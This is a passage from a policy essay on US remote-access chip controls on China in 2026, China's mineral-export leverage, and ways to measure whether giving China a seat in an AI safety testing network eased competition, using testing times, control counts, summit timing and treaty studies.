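Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt from the data-centre control. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. Ending the Diffusion Rule removes its control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar computing power. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still rent enough chips to run many services, but it would struggle to train a leading model.

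The rule could have a large effect. Before it, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rentals and another 7% from smuggling by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Those sources total about 40%, but the actual loss depends on enforcement, the licences officials grant and how quickly China can make its own chips.

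The bureau's legal position may also cause disputes. It now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered rented computing, but it had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Three of the five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO, but SESEC lists neither Singapore nor Thailand as a member. The rule's stated reason for choosing the five is the risk that buyers will divert chips, and no evidence connects the choice with WAICO. If membership had been the reason, Singapore and Thailand would not be on the list. Singapore faces the new licence requirement even though it belongs to the Network, a safety body that includes the United States, and has led some of the Network's joint tests.

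### How China responded

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

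A week later China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. In December 2024 it had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons, but it suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension, which was about to expire, to 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

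China kept its leverage. It still requires licences for these minerals and forbids sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The trade truce runs to 10 January, and the suspension now ends about two weeks later. If talks on the truce fail, China can restore the ban quickly.

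### Whether talks have bought relief

No public evidence shows that the United States has relaxed a chip control because China took part in an AI summit, a testing project or a safety dialogue. The October 2023 controls came two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and the December 2024 controls came 16 days after Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The new rule came out on 16 November and took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

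China has instead used its mineral exports to get export controls eased. When the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain since then, in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals. That bargain was already under strain before the November rule because American officials thought the magnets were arriving too slowly.

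China has more leverage when it withholds magnets than when it withholds its testers from a safety meeting. An American factory that runs out of magnets has to stop production, so the harm is immediate. If China's testers miss a safety meeting, the harm to the United States is uncertain and may come years later, and China loses the benefit of the meeting too.

There is just as little evidence that controls have won concessions in safety talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government had put the understanding in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control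 of military SI*. The understanding resembles the Lima principle, which Biden obtained without offering any relief from controls.

Washington could have linked export controls to its AI dialogue with China. Bessent helped set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His department and the National Security Council also wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). He was therefore involved in both and could have offered a trade, but after the summit he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

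Relief might also matter less to China than it once did. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. After the rule came out, shares in the developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6% at one point, while those of China's largest chipmaker rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the restriction to hurt Chinese AI developers and help their domestic suppliers. If those suppliers catch up, Washington will have less to offer in return for a safety agreement.

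### Do controls make cooperation impossible?

Critics of the controls can argue that no government will discuss the safety of its best models with a rival that is trying to stop it from building them. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The same report, carried by The Business Times, warned that the dispute might affect the first session of the AI dialogue. In the race models described earlier, greater enmity makes each side more willing to cut safety, which gives the critics' argument some support.

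The events of November 2026 show that the claim does not always hold. Three days after the rule appeared, Xi welcomed Trump and, according to China, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. China has been willing to break off talks over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Export controls may still be one reason the two sides have not cooperated more deeply. The measures they agreed on in 2026 require little sacrifice, and they have yet to exchange results on unreleased models or accept a limit on what their developers may build. The effect of the controls is hard to test because the AI safety institutes and the summits all began after October 2022, so there is no period without broad chip controls to compare. Secrecy and competition between companies would also discourage such exchanges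 even without the controls.

### Does a lead make cooperation affordable?

Supporters of controls can reply that a country needs a lead before it can slow down without falling behind. If an American developer is six months ahead and spends four months on extra safety tests, it is still two months ahead when it releases its model. If controls stretched the lead to nine months, it could spend seven months on tests and still be two months ahead. Amodei's case for pacing depends on a similar calculation. Bessent made a related claim in November, that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

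The United States had a lead in 2026, and Trump agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue with China that year, so holding a lead and imposing export controls did not prevent talks. But his government didn't offer to give up any of its lead for a joint slowdown, and he opposed global rules. The argument assumes that the leading country will use its extra months for safety, and nothing in the 2026 record shows the government asking for that.

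It is also unclear how much of the lead the controls created. The argument conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which the leader waits for its rival to catch up.

I find the second argument more plausible in principle, because controls and safety talks have run side by side for three years. But it supports controls as a route to cooperation only if the government says in advance how large a lead would be enough and what it would offer the rival once it had that lead.

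Early 2027 will test both arguments better than 2026 did. The trade truce expires on 10 January, the minerals suspension expires on 27 January, and the data centres' 90-day period ends in mid-February. If China then restores its minerals ban but keeps sending officials to the AI dialogue, it is treating safety as a separate subject. If it cancels the dialogue because of the chip rule, the critics will have a much stronger case.

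## Judging whether membership changed competition

To judge whether admitting a rival state eased competition, an observer has to measure each kind of competitive pressure separately, because one can rise while another falls. The observer then has to estimate what would have happened if the state had not been admitted.

### What to count

Testing time, the number of days between testers receiving a finished model and its public release, is a better measure of speed than the time between a developer's major releases. A developer that fears being overtaken will be tempted to shorten testing, while a long gap between releases may only mean that a model turned out badly. Developers announce their release dates, and Epoch AI and the testing institutes already use them to work out how far apart American and Chinese models are. Some developers also describe their tests when they release a model,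 but nobody appears to publish testing times as a regular series. A testing body could start one by asking its members to record when testers received each model and when it was released.

Denial of technology is better documented. The US government publishes its export rules in the Federal Register, its official journal, and China's Commerce Ministry announces its own. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, records when each was announced, took effect and ended. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), written for members of Congress, lists American chip controls from October 2022 to September 2025.

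To judge competition over rules, an observer can count rival proposals on the same subject and states that belong to both sides' bodies. China's foreign ministry and UK AISI publish most of the membership figures, and SESEC monitors Chinese standards. It is harder to find out which guidance a state adopts when two bodies disagree, because that requires reading national laws and purchasing rules case by case.

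| Pressure | Measure | Main sources | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time between releases; testing time before release | Developers, Epoch AI, testing institutes | Most testing times, and models that developers use only internally |
| Denial | New controls and listings by either government | Federal Register, China's Commerce Ministry, Global Trade Alert | Private letters to companies, and measures that officials drop before announcing them |
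| Rule-making | Rival proposals, shared members, conflicting standards | Foreign ministries, UK AISI, SESEC | Which rules states follow in practice |

### Why a count of controls can mislead

Two careful people can count the same controls and get different totals. Global Trade Alert splits the American announcement of 7 October 2022 into at least two measures, while the Congressional Research Service counts it as one. Some measures never appear in the Federal Register. The public learned of the 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip from a company filing, and of a similar one for chip-design software from a supplier's press release.

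It also matters whether a new rule tightens or eases controls. In January 2026 the United States changed its export rule for some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Anyone who counts every new rule as a restriction would record this easing as a new act of denial.

Restrictions can also grow while the number of listed companies stays the same. The US Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, would extend restrictions to many unlisted foreign companies by covering any that are at least half owned by listed parties. Ownership stakes are combined, so a company would be covered if two companies on the Entity List owned 30% and 20% of it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

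The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). At almost the same time, China added two months to its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organizations, which it had listed in April 2025. Its Commerce Ministry attributed the decision to the two countries' trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The American suspension ends on the same date as the trade truce, so a count for late 2026 would show restraint on both sides that had nothing to do with an AI body. The Congressional Research Service also notes reports that the Commerce Department held back controls during the 2025 tariff talks.

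### When relations were already improving

Governments tend to admit a rival when relations with it have improved, and they also tend to impose fewer restrictions on it at such times. Membership and restraint can therefore occur together even if neither causes the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that relations improve in half of all periods. A body admits the rival in 60% of those periods and in 20% of the others. New controls fall in 70% of the periods when relations improve and in 30% of the others, and membership has no effect at all. Three-quarters of admissions then happen while relations are improving, against one-third of non-admissions:

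controls fall after admission = (0.75 × 70%) + (0.25 × 30%) = 60%

controls fall without admission = (0.33 × 70%) + (0.67 × 30%) ≈ 43%

Admission appears to make restraint 17 percentage points more likely, but the whole difference comes from the timing. Timing can also make admission look harmful. If governments invite a rival because an accident or a sudden advance has frightened them, competition may get worse afterwards for reasons the invitation didn't cause.

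Researchers usually judge whether membership changed competition by comparing many cases that are alike except for membership. AI governance offers too few cases for this, with one main rival state, a handful of bodies and about three years of history. An older case such as the Soviet Union in the IAEA adds decades of observation, but it is still one case, and the IAEA's members were competing over a different technology.

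### A trend that began before the AI bodies

In research collaboration, an old trend could easily be mistaken for the effect of a recent decision. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, April 2026) uses OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, to study 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and about 1.24 million other papers that cite them. For each year, the study builds one network of joint papers between countries and another of citations.

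Raw counts favour large countries, so the researchers asked whether each pair worked together more than its size would predict. In 2021, for instance, Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52. But the French papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's. For every year, the researchers generated 500 random networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total of joint papers. They then scored each real pair against the random ones:

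z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

If two countries wrote 600 joint papers, and the random networks averaged 1,000 for that pair with a standard deviation of 500, the pair's score would be −0.8. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021. By that standard, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they did not have one with each other.

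The score for the United States and China fell between 2000 and 2021, for both joint papers and citations. Since 2008 they have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries. The number of these papers kept rising, but more slowly than the number expected from their total output. Two other ways of building the random networks gave the same result.

This divergence began more than a decade before the first AI summit, the Network or the broad chip controls. If China had joined the Network in 2024 and the score had kept falling, membership wouldn't have been the cause. Exclusion can't explain all of a later fall either. A change in the score's slope after admission could count as an effect, but the study's data stop too early to show one.

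I would also hesitate to treat the score as a measure of rivalry. The most productive countries in the European Union diverged from one another over the same period, though France and Germany aren't generally seen as being in an AI race. Large research systems may diverge because they find more of their partners at home or among smaller neighbours. Research ties also didn't predict membership. Singapore and South Korea moved closer to China and away from the United States on this measure, yet both later joined the Network.

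The data in *Polarization and Integration* end before the chip controls, but *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) has later data. It finds that the share of machine-learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that joint papers by the two countries roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic closed borders in the same period, so politics is only one possible cause.

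### Do chip controls follow AI summits?

A critic of inclusion might say that Washington keeps restricting China's chips soon after attending a summit with it. Public dates allow a rough check. The summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris ended on 2 November 2023, 22 May 2024 and 11 February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's list covers the 1,096 days from October 2022 to September 2025. Five of the new controls in the earlier table of chip measures fall in that period.

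Only the Paris summit was followed within 90 days by one of the five, the licence requirement for the H20, which Nvidia learned of on 9 April 2025, 57 days later. The observed share is therefore 1/3, or 33%. If the five measures had fallen on random days, the chance that at least one landed in a given 90-day window would be:

1 − (1 − 90/1,096)⁵ ≈ 35%

The two figures are almost the same, but small changes in the counting rules alter the comparison. The United States announced its October 2023 controls 16 days before the Bletchley summit ended, but they took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Counting by effective date makes Bletchley a second hit. Adding company listings, letters and official guidance from the Congressional Research Service gives about 11 measures.

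| How to count | Summits followed by a measure | Observed share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main measures, by announcement | 1 of 3 | 33% | 35% |
| The same five, with the October 2023 rules dated from 17 November | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| About 11 measures, by announcement | 1 of 3 | 33% | 61% |

Three summits are too few to tell whether summits provoke controls, as the second row might suggest, or hold them back, as the third might. With a 35% chance of a hit per summit, luck alone would produce no hits in 28% of sets of three summits and three hits in about 4%. Even if summits halved the chance of a new control, a standard statistical test would need about 50 summits to detect the effect four times out of five, which would take decades at the recent rate.

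The calculation leaves out the New Delhi summit of February 2026 because the list of controls ends before it. Including this fourth summit would make the observed share in the first row either 25% or 50%, so the result can differ by 25 points depending on one event.

The calculation has two other faults that more summits wouldn't fix. First, the five measures weren't randomly timed. Three of them came within about four months around a change of president, and officials prepare such rules long before they announce them. Second, China attended at least part of all three summits, and the calculation compares the weeks after a summit with other weeks, so it doesn't show how summits with China differ from summits without it.

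### Does joining change what states do?

Political scientists have far more data on this question for older organizations, and they still disagree. One dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which members promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current business. In yearly records for up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, states that had signed restricted payments 26% of the time, compared with 76% for states that hadn't. From these figures, signing would seem to have greatly reduced restrictions.

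But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that many signatories had changed their behaviour before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% in the four years before signing, partly because the Fund encouraged states to sign once they had removed their restrictions. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. George Downs and two colleagues had argued more generally in 1996 that high compliance proves little, because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

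An earlier study by Beth Simmons found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein tried to allow for unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and estimated the reduction at 13 points. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can select willing states and also make them more likely to comply, because a government has more reputation to lose once it has signed. If a state drops its restrictions early because it plans to sign, part of the fall before signing is also an effect of the treaty. They found that von Stein's correction for selection reduced the estimated effect of signing only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a state's last restriction. Much of the remaining gap between the two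 studies came from other choices, especially how each handled time. When they matched signatories with similar nonsignatories, the effect was close to Simmons's original estimate.

Their theoretical point seems right to me, and it means that evidence of selection doesn't prove that membership is useless. But the two sides' main estimates differed by a factor of two even with 3,100 yearly observations and a behaviour that was easy to define, so we shouldn't expect a firmer answer from three summits.

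Finance may also be an unusually favourable subject. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarize their review of 224 studies, which found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members intended. Security treaties had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice linked to better results, and transparency and oversight were not. This is discouraging for a testing network that has no power to punish anyone. Treaties negotiated by larger groups also tended to have weaker effects, although that finding is only suggestive.

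One result in the same review is more favorable to inclusion. Studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think contact during the negotiations may therefore matter more than the legal obligation. If so, a body with no binding rules could still have some influence.

In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) studied how Chinese diplomats were influenced by their work in the Conference on Disarmament, the nuclear test ban talks, the Convention on Conventional Weapons and a regional security forum in Asia between 1980 and 2000. He looked for three processes: mimicking, in which newcomers copy others; social influence, in which they seek approval or avoid embarrassment; and persuasion, in which they change their minds. He concluded that growing contact in these institutions led Chinese officials to accept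 more cooperative arms control commitments, including ones that limited China itself.

This is the most relevant support for giving China a seat, because it concerns the same country and includes subjects where cooperation carried a military disadvantage. But it is a limited guide to AI. China was opening up to the world in those decades, which could have made its diplomats both more active and more cooperative. A country can also commit to a treaty without slowing its arms programme. And the people who would sit in an AI body, such as officials and researchers from CnAISDA's member institutions, mostly don't decide when Alibaba or DeepSeek releases a model, so those companies might carry on as before even if the members sincerely changed their minds.

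### Results that would count for and against

Suppose the Network gave CnAISDA a seat in one working group. Supporters and opponents should write down what they expect before the first meeting and agree to check it after, say, two years. They would also need a comparison group. If Chinese developers that took part in the working group's tests went from 20 days of testing to 35, and other Chinese developers went from 20 to 30, at most five of the 15 extra days could be attributed to the seat. Even those five might be due to more careful companies volunteering.

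For controls, the broader count above gives a starting point, averaging nearly four American measures a year. An assessment would also need a count of Chinese measures.

| Pressure | Would count for inclusion | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Testing times rise more at participating Chinese developers than at others, and American developers don't shorten theirs | Testing times fall on either side after members share results, and developers cite the rival's progress as the reason |
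| Denial | New controls and listings by both governments fall below their earlier rates, and stay there even if the trade truce ends | A government bases a new control or listing on something that leaked from the group |
| Rule-making | China's regulators accept tests that use the group's method, and WAICO recommends the same method to its members | China issues a conflicting standard while the group's draft is still open, or the other members move the work to a smaller group |

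The other members could also check whether test questions had leaked by keeping a second set of equally hard questions that CnAISDA never sees. If later Chinese models gained 20 points on the shared set and five on the hidden one, while American models gained about the same on both, the most likely explanation would be that someone had trained on the shared questions. If the Chinese models also gained about the same on both sets, opponents would have to drop the claim that this seat had helped Chinese developers prepare for the test.
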